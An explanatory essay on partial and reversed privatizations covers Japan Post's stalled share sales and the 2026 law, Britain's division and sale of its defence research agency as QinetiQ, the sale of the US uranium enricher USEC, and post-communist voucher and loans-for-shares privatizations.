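The bank and insurer needed few employees because they paid the post offices to serve their customers. The post offices therefore depended on fees from two companies that the government planned to sell.

Customers noticed the division before a sale could benefit anyone. In a typical rural office with ten staff, the same people had delivered mail in the morning and collected savings in the afternoon. After the division, four worked for the mail company and six for the post office company, and a postman could no longer take a deposit.

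The sale was slow to start. According to Ito's *The Present Stage of Postal Privatization*, the first plan was to list the bank and insurer on the stock market by 2011. The holding company brought the target forward to fiscal 2010, but abandoned it after the financial crisis of autumn 2008.

### How the opponents came back

The opponents had started to recover well before then. Nine days after the upper house vote in 2005, LDP rebels founded the People's New Party, which won four seats that September. Koizumi left office a year later, and his successor, Shinzo Abe, soon let eleven of the rebels back into the LDP. In July 2007 the opposition won control of the upper house. That October, when privatization began, the opposition introduced a bill there to stop the share sales, but the lower house later rejected it.

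In August 2009 the Democratic Party of Japan won a landslide in the lower house. It needed allies in the upper house, so it formed a coalition with two small parties. Shizuka Kamei, who led one of them, the People's New Party, became minister for postal reform. In December the Diet passed a law that stopped all sales of shares in the holding company, the bank and the insurer until a further law set a date. The LDP, which had won the 2005 election on postal privatization, stayed away from the lower house vote, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Bill to freeze sale of Japan Post shares passed through Lower House* (2009).

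The government still owned every share in the holding company, so it could also change how the companies were run. In October 2009 a former head of the finance ministry's civil service replaced the holding company's chief executive, who had come from a private bank. Kamei wanted the company to give permanent jobs to temporary workers who asked for them. It relaxed its requirements and gave permanent jobs to 8,438 people in the 2010 fiscal year, according to *Launch and Listing of the New Japan Post Group*, part of the company's history. Kamei's demand is the kind that politicians make of state firms in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

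The new government wanted to go further and repeal the privatization law. Its bills of April 2010 would have merged the holding company, the mail company and the post offices back into one company and required it to keep more than a third of the bank and insurer permanently. The bills lapsed when the prime minister resigned. The coalition then lost its majority in the upper house, and a second set of bills stalled for more than a year.

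The earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 broke the deadlock because the government needed money for rebuilding. A law passed that year required it to sell shares in the holding company as soon as possible, so the Diet had to lift the freeze. The Democrats, the LDP and the LDP's former coalition partner agreed on a compromise, which became law in April 2012. The holding company still had to aim to sell all of the bank and insurer, but "as early as possible" instead of by 2017. The law also merged the mail and post office companies and required post offices to provide basic savings and insurance services, as well as mail, throughout the country.

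### What the state still holds

The holding company, the bank and the insurer all went public on 4 November 2015. Investors paid about ¥1.4 trillion in total for 11% of each. When the original deadline passed in September 2017, the holding company still held about 89% of the votes in both the bank and the insurer.

The government sold its shares in the holding company faster. By 2021 it had raised about ¥4 trillion that it had promised to spend on rebuilding, and had reduced its stake almost to the one-third minimum. These sales did not reduce the holding company's control of the bank. The finance minister held 37.23% of the holding company's shares in September 2025, according to Japan Post Holdings' list of major shareholders.

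In June 2025 the holding company reduced its votes in the bank from 50.40% to 49.90% by putting about 18 million shares into a trust. Japan Post Holdings' *Notice Concerning Partial Disposal of Shares of Common Stock* (2025) explains that the bank no longer needs the government's permission to enter a new line of business and only has to notify ministers. But the holding company still counts the bank as a subsidiary, because under accounting rules it has effective control. The state's 37.23% stake in the holding company gives it a claim on about 19% of the bank's profits (37.23% of 49.90%), but its influence over the bank is much greater.

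The government also has powers over the holding company that do not depend on owning shares. The communications ministry must approve the company's choice of directors, use of surplus funds and annual business plan. Japan Post therefore does not meet the legal test for the end of state control, even though private investors own most of the holding company.

### The law of 2026

In June 2025 members of the Diet introduced a bill to make the state's indirect hold on the bank and insurer more secure. It did not pass, but a second version, introduced on 11 June 2026, became law eight days later. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Postal Privatization Revision Clears Diet* (2026), the holding company must keep more than a third of the bank and insurer "for the foreseeable future". From the 2027 fiscal year, the government will pay about ¥65 billion a year to keep post offices open, partly from dividends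 on its shares in the holding company. The law also makes work for local governments part of the post offices' core business.

Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Amended Act on Fiscal Measures, Etc. for JAPAN POST HD* (2026) reports that the government must also consider, within two years, merging the holding company with the mail company, which would undo more of the 2005 division. The insurer will need approval for its agency contracts with the post offices, which previously required only notice. The rating agency already assumed that the state would help the holding company in trouble, and it says that regular payments could lead it to give that expected support more weight in the company's credit rating. If so, lenders would have another reason to prefer that the state stay involved, as lenders to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do.

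Small lenders that compete with the bank objected. The National Central Society of Credit Cooperatives (2026) complained that the path to full privatization was now unclear. It asked the government not to relax the limits on the bank, such as the cap on deposits, while the state still indirectly owned part of it.

### Why the slow schedule mattered

Koizumi needed to win only one election to pass the privatization laws, but his successors had to stay committed to them for twelve years. If a government hostile to the sale had a one in ten chance of taking office each year, a two-year sale would have an 81% chance of finishing before that happened, and a ten-year sale only a 35% chance.

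The schedule also left the plan without defenders. When the Diet froze the sales in 2009, more than four years after Koizumi's victory, no private investor owned shares, so none would lose money if the sales stopped. Voters had not had a chance to discover that they gained from the reform, as they do in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, because they had seen only the inconvenient part, the division of their post offices. But the postmasters still had their jobs and their organisation. In the 2019 upper house election, their candidate won about 600,000 personal votes, more than anyone else on the LDP's national list.

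A faster sale would have been difficult, because the bank was huge and share prices collapsed in 2008, but the government could have sold the insurer first. At its 2015 share price, the insurer was worth about ¥1.3 trillion, slightly less than investors paid that year for 11% of all three companies. Selling all of it at once would probably have lowered the price, but by 2009 the insurer could have had private owners with a reason to oppose a freeze.

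The schedule only partly explains the reversal. The 2005 concession had already allowed the holding company to keep shares after 2017, and the financial crisis delayed the listing before the opponents took office. The LDP, which had carried out the privatization, could have restored a deadline when it returned to power in December 2012. It did not, and by then it no longer wanted to finish the privatization quickly.

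### Did rural post offices justify the retreat?

Defenders of state control argued that private owners of the bank and insurer would not pay village post offices to serve customers at a loss, so many offices would close. In 2001 the head of the postmasters' association said that privatization had halved the number of post offices in Germany (Post & Parcel, *Anachronistic 'special post office' system should be reviewed*). At public meetings in 2009 and 2010, customers told the company that they feared closures in remote areas.

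Suppose a village post office costs ¥20 million a year to run and earns ¥8 million from mail. The bank and insurer pay it the other ¥12 million under contract, although their business there is worth only ¥5 million to them. A holding company that owns all three can tolerate the ¥7 million loss, but outside shareholders in the bank and insurer would want to end the contract, and the office would then have to close.

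Koizumi's laws tried to deal with this problem by requiring a nationwide network of post offices and creating a ¥1 trillion fund to pay for unprofitable services. But at 2% interest, the fund would have earned only ¥20 billion a year. In the 2026 fiscal year the bank and insurer are paying about ¥333 billion towards the network, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Promotion of Postal Administration* (2026). That is almost ¥14 million for each of the roughly 24,000 offices. The network is about as large as it was before privatization, and the ministry says it matters more now because local governments and other services have been closing their own branches. Nobody knows how many post offices would have closed if the holding company had completed the sale.

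The ¥333 billion also weakens universal service as an argument for keeping the shares, though it remains a good argument for the subsidies. The bank and insurer pay the ¥333 billion under a law passed in 2018, so the Diet could require private owners to pay it too, although they would lobby to reduce it. The new ¥65 billion grant does not depend on who owns the bank either. A government that wanted rural post offices but owned no bank would probably pay for the offices directly instead of buying a one-third stake in a bank.

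In August 2026, after mail had lost money for four years, the ministry also began studying whether to have fewer mailboxes and less frequent deliveries, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Postal Services on Chopping Block*. The ministry's expert panel is due to make recommendations by about the summer of 2027.

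## What happened when states sold defence research and nuclear enterprises?

Defence laboratories and uranium plants are harder to sell than Japan Post's bank and insurer, which investors could value by comparing them with other banks and insurers. Some of the work at these laboratories and plants is secret, and their managers often know much more about the business than the ministers selling it. Even so, Britain sold most of its defence research agency, which became the company QinetiQ, and the United States sold its uranium enrichment business, USEC.

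### Dividing Britain's defence laboratories

The Defence Evaluation and Research Agency (DERA) had about 12,000 staff, who did research for the Ministry of Defence, tested weapons and advised it on which to buy. Between 1992 and 1998 the ministry cut its research budget by more than 40% in real terms. DERA's managers suggested several ways to cope, including private investment, which they said would bring the Treasury much more money than leaving the agency as it was. The ministry chose private investment in 1998 without independently checking the managers' case, according to *The privatisation of QinetiQ* (2007), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending auditor.

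At first the ministry wanted to sell nearly all of DERA. The US Department of Defense objected, because American scientists shared results with DERA on the understanding that it was part of the British government. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2000), the MP Sir Michael Spicer quoted a US naval scientist who feared that government secrets would reach the new company. The ministry then decided to keep about a quarter of the staff in what became the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

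In late 2000, experts from DERA and the ministry worked out which divisions, teams and individuals each organisation needed, as a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2002). The state kept the chemical and biological defence laboratories at Porton Down and most of the Centre for Defence Analysis, whose models informed decisions on policy and equipment. It also kept about 900 people who managed research with allies, advised the ministry or worked on sensitive projects. Nuclear weapons research was not part of this decision because it belonged to a separate organisation.

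Secrecy was only one reason for keeping work in government. The UK government's *Criteria for the science and technology procurement decision process*, written after the split, requires new research to stay inside government if, for example, it uses material that officials will not share with companies, a foreign partner refuses to let a company do it, or ministers will not rely on outside advice alone. An unclassified comparison of two firms' tanks may therefore have to stay in government, even though a company with cleared staff can do a secret project.

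The House of Commons Defence Committee thought the risks of the sale far outweighed the benefits, according to Public Finance's *MPs slam revised plans for defence research sell-off* (2000). One risk was that QinetiQ would advise the ministry on a purchase while hoping to supply part of it. Officials had split the agency but still had to supervise the part they were selling, and the ministry made QinetiQ report every such conflict. By June 2006 QinetiQ had reported more than 310. The ministry required it to keep separate teams, computers and files in 43% of these cases, and QinetiQ dropped the work in another 21%.

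### The sale to Carlyle

QinetiQ became a separate company in July 2001, still wholly owned by the state. Share prices were low, so the ministry looked for a private partner before listing the company on the stock market. The ministry was also under pressure to sell quickly, because the Treasury had agreed to credit its budget with £250 million if it completed a sale by the end of March 2003.

In September 2002 the ministry chose the Carlyle Group, an American private equity firm, which valued QinetiQ at £374 million. But the two sides had not yet agreed on who would cover the pension fund's deficit or on the terms of QinetiQ's most important contract, the Long Term Partnering Agreement. Under it, QinetiQ would run the ministry's test ranges for 25 years and earn up to £5.6 billion. Carlyle, now facing only a reserve bidder, negotiated the valuation down to £319 million. In February 2003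 it paid £42 million for 33.8% of the company, and employees bought another 3.7%.

The ministry listed QinetiQ in February 2006 and sold its remaining 19% stake in 2008. It kept a special share, which lets it block contracts that would give outsiders unacceptable influence over the company. It can also force a shareholder with a serious conflict of interest, such as a weapons manufacturer, to reduce its stake below 10%.

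### Who knew what QinetiQ was worth?

QinetiQ's shares were worth £125 million when Carlyle invested and £1.3 billion, including £150 million of new money, at the flotation three years later. The National Audit Office calculated how much each group of investors gained.

| Investor | Investment in 2003 | Value at flotation | Value per £1 invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten top managers | £0.54 million | £107 million | £200 |
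| 245 other senior managers | £0.45 million | £65 million | £145 |
| Carlyle | £42 million | £374 million | £9 |
| Ministry of Defence | £78 million (shares it kept) | £690 million | £9 |

The managers gained so much more partly because they put all their money into ordinary shares, which rose with the value of the company. Nine tenths of the ministry's and Carlyle's investment was in preference shares, which paid a fixed 9% a year. The managers also received extra shares if the other investors' holdings more than tripled in value, and the top ten managers received still more if those holdings more than quadrupled. These bonuses increased the top ten's stake from 3.9% to 9.2%.

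Without the bonuses, the top ten would still have made about £85 for each £1. The ministry's ordinary shares returned about £78 for each £1, so comparing £200 with £9 exaggerates how much better the managers' terms were. The managers would also have lost their whole investment if the company's shares had risen by less than a fifth before the flotation.

The managers' influence over the sale is a more serious problem. They helped assess the bids and objected to bidders from industry. The finance director discussed the bonus scheme with Carlyle before the final bids, and the chief executive, Sir John Chisholm, proposed how many shares each manager should get. The ministry approved the scheme after modelling no more than fivefold growth, which would have given Chisholm at most £10 million. His shares were worth £26 million at the flotation.

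The National Audit Office concluded that the ministry might have got more from Carlyle. Its consultants estimated that the business had been worth between £341 million and £513 million. The ministry replied that such valuations were theoretical, that Carlyle's offer was the only real test of the price, and that Carlyle might have withdrawn if the sale had taken longer. But Carlyle's offer was a weak test of the business's value because no other bidder had made an acceptable one.

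Keeping most of the shares limited the cost of any mistake. If QinetiQ was worth £427 million and the ministry sold 37.5% of it at a valuation of £319 million, it lost

0.375 × (427 − 319) = £40.5 million

If it had sold the whole company at that price, it would have lost £108 million. A government that knows less than the buyer can protect itself by selling in stages, although Japan's experience shows that a slow sale gives opponents time to stop it.

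The auditors also thought smaller rewards would have produced similar growth. The ministry disagreed, saying smaller rewards might have reduced the taxpayer's return. In June 2008 the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-Fourth Report* accused the managers of "profiteering at the expense of the taxpayer" and said the ministry could have received £90 million more. The Ministry of Defence (2008) called this figure "pure speculation". Much of the £90 million depends on the assumption that the company would have grown just as much if the managers had received fewer shares, which the ministry disputed.

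In its formal reply that October, the government said that people should judge the managers' returns against the more than £800 million raised for taxpayers (Shifrin, 2008, *Government responds to Qinetiq furore*). The state did well, but that does not show it needed to pay the managers so much. QinetiQ's growth came almost entirely from buying American companies, and defence and technology shares were rising anyway.

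### Uranium enrichment and the Russian deal

Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises this share to between 3% and 5% for most power stations and to about 90% for bombs. The US government's plants at Paducah, Kentucky, and Portsmouth, Ohio, enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through more than a thousand porous barriers, which lighter molecules cross slightly faster. This method used a great deal of electricity, and European companies were already using centrifuges, which need less than a tenth as much.

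By the 1990s the American plants no longer made uranium for bombs and instead served power companies. Congress created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC) in 1992 as a government company to run the business. The government sold USEC on the stock market in July 1998, raising about $1.9 billion for the Treasury, according to the GAO. The Energy Department kept the two plants and leased them to USEC.

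USEC had another job that had little to do with profit. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over twenty years, for about $12 billion. Russia would dilute the uranium to reactor grade before shipping it. The US government made USEC its only agent for these purchases, so USEC had to buy and resell a product that competed with its own.

Suppose a company sells ten million units of uranium enrichment a year at $100 each. Making one more unit costs it $60, mostly for electricity, and buying one from Russia costs $85. If it buys a million units instead of making them, its profit falls by $25 million a year. If the extra supply also lowers the market price by $3, its profit falls by another $30 million. About 5.5 tonnes of bomb uranium contains a million units and is enough for roughly 200 simple weapons. A government would probably pay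 $55 million to get rid of that many weapons, but the company's shareholders would get nothing for the lost profit.

Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers until 1997, opposed the sale, arguing that a private USEC would have an incentive to keep Russian uranium out of the country because imports lowered prices and took work from its plants. In *National security for sale* he joked that the plan's supporters had been looking for something nobody else had thought of privatizing. The government could have had an agent with no plants of its own buy the uranium, but investors would probably have paid less for USEC if somebody else had controlled the Russian supply.

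USEC put its profits first even when the state owned all of it. The Arms Control Association's *Decision Time for the HEU Deal* reports that in July 1996 Russia offered uranium from 18 tonnes of bomb material, and USEC refused to take more than 12 tonnes' worth because its own production would become less profitable. USEC was then what Shleifer and Vishny call a corporatized firm, with public owners and commercially minded managers. Private shareholders therefore did not create the conflict, but selling USEC made it harder for the government to overrule the managers.

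The government knew about the problem. Two months before the sale, Clinton issued an order, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2014), that set up a committee to oversee the private company and the Russian deal. The government also kept the right to appoint another agent. But in 1999 USEC threatened to resign as agent and asked for up to $200 million in federal aid. It withdrew the threat that December without getting the money, according to the Arms Control Association's *After Stumble, 'HEU Deal' Back on Track*.

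Critics feared that the sale of USEC would wreck the deal. *Putting National Security First* (Keeny, 1998) warned that the deal's future was in serious jeopardy. Russia still delivered uranium from all 500 tonnes, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013. Stiglitz was right about USEC's incentives, but they only delayed the disarmament programme.

### From USEC to Centrus

Before the sale, Representative Dan Schaefer, whose subcommittee examined the plan, worried that the government might be "forced back into this business" if USEC could not survive on its own (Government Executive, 2001). USEC's shares, sold to investors for $14.25, were worth less than $5 by 2000.

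USEC had promised the Treasury that it would run both plants until 2005, but the promise would lapse if the company's credit rating fell too far. The rating fell in early 2000, and USEC stopped enrichment at Portsmouth in May 2001. The Energy Department then paid to keep that plant on standby. Less than a year after the sale, USEC had also dropped a laser enrichment method that government scientists had developed. It chose centrifuges instead, but could not raise enough money to build a full plant.

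After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut its reactors and demand for enrichment fell. USEC stopped enrichment at Paducah in May 2013, and the Russian deal ended that December. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2014. It emerged that September as Centrus Energy, owned almost entirely by its creditors, and continued to resell enriched uranium, much of it from Russia.

The closures left the United States without a plant that could enrich uranium for military use. A European-owned plant in New Mexico supplies power stations, but international agreements restrict its technology to peaceful purposes. The government had enough uranium in stock to meet its military needs for many years, but it did not want to lose the skills. It had committed $280 million to USEC's centrifuge programme from 2012, and after the bankruptcy Oak Ridge National Laboratory took over managing the work.

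In 2019 the Energy Department hired Centrus to build sixteen centrifuges at the Portsmouth site, at a cost of about $115 million. The centrifuges began producing a more highly enriched fuel for new types of reactor in October 2023. Congress banned most imports of Russian uranium in 2024, with waivers until the end of 2027. In January 2026 the department awarded $900 million to a Centrus subsidiary to expand enrichment, and the same amount to each of two other companies. The three awards total $2.7 billion, more than the $1.9 billion the Treasury received in 1998, before adjusting for inflation, though they will pay for newer technology and fund more than one supplier.

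### Why the two sales turned out differently

Britain could separate much of its sensitive work from the business it sold because that work depended on particular teams, who could move to another building and remain state employees. The same machines can enrich uranium for power stations or for weapons, so when the American government sold its civilian enrichment business, USEC, it also lost most of its ability to restart military production. The government still owned the plants, but they were obsolete, and USEC decided whether to replace them.

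QinetiQ did better than USEC, even though it relied more on government customers. Power companies bought nearly all of USEC's product, while the Ministry of Defence still provided 57% of QinetiQ's revenue in 2006. But USEC's customers could turn to cheaper suppliers, whereas QinetiQ had a contract that paid the fixed costs of the test ranges however much anyone used them.

Inside knowledge also affected the two sales differently. QinetiQ's managers used their position to get good terms, and the British state probably sold its first shares too cheaply. The Nation's *Insider Enrichment* alleged that insider dealing in the USEC sale brought its officials and advisers millions of dollars. Outside investors did worst in that sale, because they paid the Treasury $14.25 a share for a company with ageing plants. Despite the high price, the sale was not a success for the American state, which later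 had to help pay for new machines.

Britain has not had to rebuild what it sold, but it still pays to use it. In May 2025 the ministry extended the testing contract by five years, to 2033, for £1.54 billion, according to QinetiQ's *LTPA extension worth £1.54 billion to modernise test & evaluation* (2025). Not all of this spending is a cost of privatization, because the state would also have to pay for the ranges if it owned them. But nobody else can run them, so QinetiQ could charge too much. The auditors advised the ministry to collect evidence of what the services should cost before each five-yearly price review.

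### Were these unwindings?

State control of QinetiQ's commercial business ended, because private owners decided which markets to enter. They expanded in the United States, and BFM Bourse's *Publication contrastée pour QinetiQ qui se sépare de ses activités aux USA* reported that the company later announced the sale of its activities there. The ministry kept control of the test ranges by replacing ownership with a contract and a special share, and it still decides what the ranges are for.

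USEC came closer to full independence from the state, although the government never sold the plants. It meets the practical test because its managers closed Portsmouth and dropped the laser project when the government would have preferred to keep the capacity. The government has since regained influence over Centrus, in a new form, by paying for its centrifuges. The case shows that a state can give up control of a firm while it still needs what the firm makes, and later have to buy some of that control back. It is not evidence that the old control was locked in, because the state had already lost it.

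## Who gained control when post-communist states gave firms up quickly?

Russia had thousands of large state firms when communism fell, and it put most of its industry into private hands in less than two years. By comparison, Britain took ten years to sell one defence company, QinetiQ. Control of the Russian firms went mainly to the people already running them. In some of the most valuable companies, it soon passed to a few bankers, and the state has since taken much of it back.

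### Why the reformers were in a hurry

By 1992 the Russian state owned its factories but could no longer run them. Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, economists who took part in the reform, write in *Privatizing Russia* (1993) that managers and workers effectively controlled state firms and that their lobbies controlled parliament. Meanwhile, officials in Moscow were trying to rebuild their old ministries as trade associations. The reformers thought that a slower privatization would stop altogether and would win little support, because voters would get little from it at first.

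Investors also thought the reform might not last. The price of privatization vouchers collapsed in December 1992, when the reformist acting prime minister, Yegor Gaidar, lost his post. It doubled after President Yeltsin won a referendum in April 1993, and more than doubled again after he disbanded parliament that autumn.

Selling the firms for cash would have been slow, because inflation had wiped out most people's savings. Boycko and his co-authors doubted that Russia as a whole was short of capital, since perhaps $15 billion had left the country in 1992. But a cash sale would have favoured people with money, and many of them had made that money through their positions in the old system.

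### One voucher, from issue to share

In November 1992, a Russian could collect a privatization voucher from a savings bank for 25 rubles, about five US cents. The voucher had a face value of 10,000 rubles, and its holder could sell it, exchange it for shares in an investment fund, or use it to bid for shares in a firm. In the first half of 1993, it sold for less than $10.

She bids for shares in a local engineering firm with 1,300 employees and 50,000 shares, about average for the early auctions. She does not name a price. The firm offers 11,000 shares, and the public hands in 5,300 vouchers, so each voucher buys

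11,000 / 5,300 = 2.1 shares

The nurse now owns about 0.004% of the firm, worth between $6 and $10.

In most Russian firms, managers and workers secured a majority before the shares were auctioned. The staff of each firm chose how to divide its shares, and in 78% of firms they chose the option that let them buy 51% of the votes at a price based on the book value of July 1992, which inflation had made very low. The Moscow Times' *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization* describes these options as a way to buy off resistance from workers and directors. Russian managers had enough allies in parliament to influence the terms for the whole country, whereas QinetiQ's managers influenced the terms of one sale.

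Two small surveys, covering 55 firms in all, found that managers and workers together held an average of 61% to 70% of the shares after some trading. In one survey, managers held only about 17% but often voted the workers' shares as well. Frydman, Pistor and Rapaczynski's *Investing in Insider-Dominated Firms* surveyed 148 investment funds with shares in about 5,000 firms and found that these outside investors had little influence over how managers ran the firms.

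The auction prices implied that all of Russian industry was worth between $5 billion and $10 billion, about as much as one large American company. They valued the truck maker ZIL, which had more than 100,000 employees, at $16 million. Boycko and his co-authors calculated that old equipment could explain only a small part of the low prices. Buyers seem to have expected managers, workers and the government to take about 99% of what the firms were worth to shareholders.

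By July 1994, two thirds of Russian industry was privately owned and 40 million Russians owned shares, according to the same economists' later book. The programme therefore met the asset test for the end of state control, but it met the practical test less well because some privatized firms still received subsidies for keeping workers they did not need.

### Loans for shares

The Russian government had kept control of many of the most valuable oil and metal companies. In late 1995 it was short of cash and faced a presidential election that the Communists seemed likely to win. It borrowed from Russian banks and pledged shares in these companies as security. If it did not repay the loans by the following autumn, the banks could sell the shares. It did not, and the banks sold the shares to companies they were connected with.

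The banks also ran the auctions that decided who could make the loans. The bank running the auction for the metal producer Norilsk Nickel disqualified a rival who had offered $355 million, then won with a bid of $170 million. Menatep, the bank of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, obtained 78% of the oil company Yukos for about $310 million. Within two years, investors valued the whole company at several billion dollars.

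The timing gave the bankers a reason to help Yeltsin, because they would not own the shares until after the election and a Communist president might have cancelled the deals. They paid for much of his campaign, and he won.

*Let's Get Privatization Right This Time Around* (2010), an opinion article in The Moscow Times, defends the scheme, which covered twelve big companies and half the oil industry. It calls the scheme the most economically successful privatization, arguing that some of the old managers were too well connected or too criminal to remove any other way. Yukos did produce much more oil under Khodorkovsky, though rising oil prices and a weaker ruble also helped. But this is an argument for bringing in new owners, which an honest auction would also have done.

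### Czech funds and Polish delays

The Czech government also used vouchers, but it gave workers and managers no large block of shares. Citizens paid about $35 for a book of points, which they could use to bid for shares themselves or entrust to an investment fund. One fund company promised to pay people ten times what they had spent, and others soon made similar offers. Funds received about two thirds of the points. Banks in which the state still held large stakes ran many of the biggest funds, so the state kept some indirect influence over firms it had given away.

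The managers of these funds could often make more by robbing a firm, which Czechs called tunnelling, than by improving it. Suppose a fund owns 20% of a firm, and its manager receives a yearly fee of 2% of the fund's assets. The manager persuades the firm to sell a machine worth $1 million to the manager's own company for $100,000. The manager gains $900,000. The fund's stake loses $180,000, which lowers the manager's yearly fee by only $3,600. The firm's other shareholders and the citizens who gave the fund their points bear nearly all the loss.

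The Czech Republic had no independent securities regulator until 1998. By then the banks had lent heavily to firms that could not repay, and the government had to cover many of the losses. It sold the largest banks to foreign owners between 1999 and 2001.

Poland moved more slowly, partly because its politicians could not agree. It sold large firms one at a time, leased many smaller ones to their staff, and began distributing vouchers only in 1995. The voucher programme covered 512 firms and gave a third of each firm's shares to a lead fund, so that someone outside the firm had a reason to watch the managers.

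| | Russia | Czech Republic | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voucher programme | 1992–94 | 1992–94 | From 1995 |
| Citizen's fee | 5 cents | About $35 | About $8 |
| Main holders afterwards | Managers and workers | Investment funds | 15 investment funds, for the firms in the programme |

Many Polish state firms began cutting costs before they were sold, because they faced competition and could no longer count on subsidies. In 1996 Poland became the first post-communist country to regain its 1989 level of output. Privatization cannot have been the main cause of the recovery, since the state still owned much of Polish industry. One drawback of privatizing slowly is that the government still controls the country's largest oil company and largest bank.

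### Did the firms improve?

Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006), in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, followed manufacturing firms that were originally state-owned. They estimated that privatization raised productivity by 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine. In Russia it lowered productivity by 3%, according to the 2005 version of the study. Selling to foreign owners raised productivity more, by between 18% and 35%, in all four countries.

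These figures depend heavily on how the study adjusts for the tendency of buyers and governments to pick better firms. Suppose a firm's productivity was already growing two percentage points a year faster than its rivals', and five years after the sale it is 12% ahead of them. A simple comparison would attribute the full 12% to privatization, but 10 points of that gain would have happened without the sale. *Does Privatization Raise Productivity?* (2005), an earlier paper by the same economists, did not adjust for such trends and put the gain at 28% in Romania and 22% in Hungary.

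Estrin, Hanousek, Kočenda and Svejnar reviewed the wider research in *The Effects of Privatization and Ownership in Transition Economies* (2009). They found that sales to domestic owners mostly helped in central Europe, though less than sales to foreigners, but had no clear effect or a negative one in Russia and other former Soviet republics. So who the new owners were seems to matter a great deal. The effect of speed is harder to judge from this research, because the countries that privatized fastest also differed in their courts, banks and access to western markets.

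Kraakman, Black and Tarassova had hoped that rapid mass privatization would revive these economies. In *Russian Privatization and Corporate Governance* (2000), they conclude that it leads to massive self-dealing by managers and controlling shareholders unless a country already has institutions to prevent it, which a country just leaving central planning is unlikely to have. They argue that Russia made matters worse by selling its largest companies cheaply to people who went on to loot them. Fox and Heller (2000), in *Corporate Governance Lessons from Russian Enterprise Fiascoes*, also blame the decision to give so many shares to insiders, and the way Soviet planners had divided industry into firms.

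The reformers reply that the realistic alternative was theft without reform. Managers of state firms were already selling subsidised oil and metals abroad and keeping the profits, and waiting for better courts would have given them more time to do it. In a 1994 article, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny argue that politics largely determined the choice of mass privatization and its design. A plan that gave insiders less would probably have failed in parliament.

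This is a good defence of the vouchers. Poland shows that tight budgets can discipline state firms, but the Russian government did not control its central bank's lending well enough to do the same. It is a much weaker defence of loans for shares, because in 1995 the government still had large stakes in the companies, other bidders were willing to pay more, and no parliamentary majority forced it to let the banks run the auctions.

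### Winners who stop halfway

Hellman (1998) argued in *Winners Take All* that the people who gained most from the first reforms did more to block later ones than the people who lost from them, such as unemployed workers and pensioners. Most economists had expected the losers to be the main opponents of reform.

Suppose a government frees foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of oil at $5 a barrel, while the world price is $18. A manager who can export a million barrels a year makes $13 million a year from the difference. Freeing the domestic price would end this profit, so the manager supports free trade but opposes freeing domestic prices. Many people would gain from free prices, but each has too little at stake to fight back. Hellman found the same pattern among bankers who opposed measures to stop inflation and new owners who opposed rules to protect other shareholders.

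In Fernandez and Rodrik's account of status quo bias, people who gain from a reform defend it once it is in place. The winners in Hellman's account do the same, but the reform they defend is only partial. A country can therefore get stuck with an arrangement that is neither state control nor a working market, although hardly anyone would have chosen it at the start.

Hellman grouped the post-communist countries by how far they had freed prices, trade and private business. The Gini coefficient in the table is a standard measure of income inequality.

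| Extent of reform | Output in 1994, as % of 1989 | Rise in Gini coefficient, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate | 57 | 53% |
| Slow | 72 | 30% |

Countries that stopped halfway did worse on both measures than countries that reformed more and countries that reformed less. Russia's inequality doubled. The governments that reformed most also had the least secure hold on office, the opposite of what we would expect if angry losers from reform were the main threat to it. Voters threw out reformist governments in six of the eleven countries that had reformed most, but by the end of 1994 the reform scores had fallen only twice, and only slightly. Hellman suggests that competitive elections helped reform by giving the losers enough power to restrain the winners.

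Hellman acknowledges that these comparisons cannot prove a cause. The advanced reformers were mostly close to western Europe and hoped to join the European Union, which could explain both their democracy and their reforms. *Perils of Polarization*, a later article, offers another explanation, in which former communists and anticommunists were each strong enough to block the other's policy but too weak to carry out their own. Looking at which reforms stalled is one way to tell the explanations apart. If early winners were responsible, they should have blocked only the measures that would cost them money, whereas a political stalemate should have held up reforms of every kind.

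The Czech Republic fits Hellman's argument better than its place among the advanced reformers suggests. It had freed prices and trade, but its securities market was weakly regulated, and the fund managers who profited from this had a strong incentive to keep it that way.

### How the Russian state came back

Hellman's figures end in 1994, when reversals were rare. In October 2003, Russian police arrested Khodorkovsky, who had been giving money to opposition parties. The tax authorities then billed Yukos for about $28 billion. In December 2004, the government auctioned the company's main production unit to an unknown firm for $9.35 billion. Within days, the state oil company, Rosneft, bought that firm. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Rosneft acquired most of what was left.

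Yukos had used doubtful schemes to avoid tax. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the company's rights, but did not find it proved that Russia's case against the company was political. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's real aim had been to bankrupt Yukos and take its assets, and awarded the main shareholders $50 billion.

The way Khodorkovsky acquired Yukos made it easier to take away. Few Russians thought the 1995 auctions had been fair, so few objected when he lost the company. The bankers had also benefited from courts and officials that money could influence, and those courts and officials gave them little protection against a president with more influence.

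Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian state has seized many more private firms. By June 2026 it had taken businesses worth an estimated 6.5 trillion rubles ($90 billion), according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Confiscates $7.6Bln in Assets in Largest Nationalization Yet* (2026). In the largest seizure, it took assets worth 550 billion rubles linked to Vadim Moshkovich, founder of the food producer Rusagro. In some other cases, prosecutors challenged privatizations from the 1990s.

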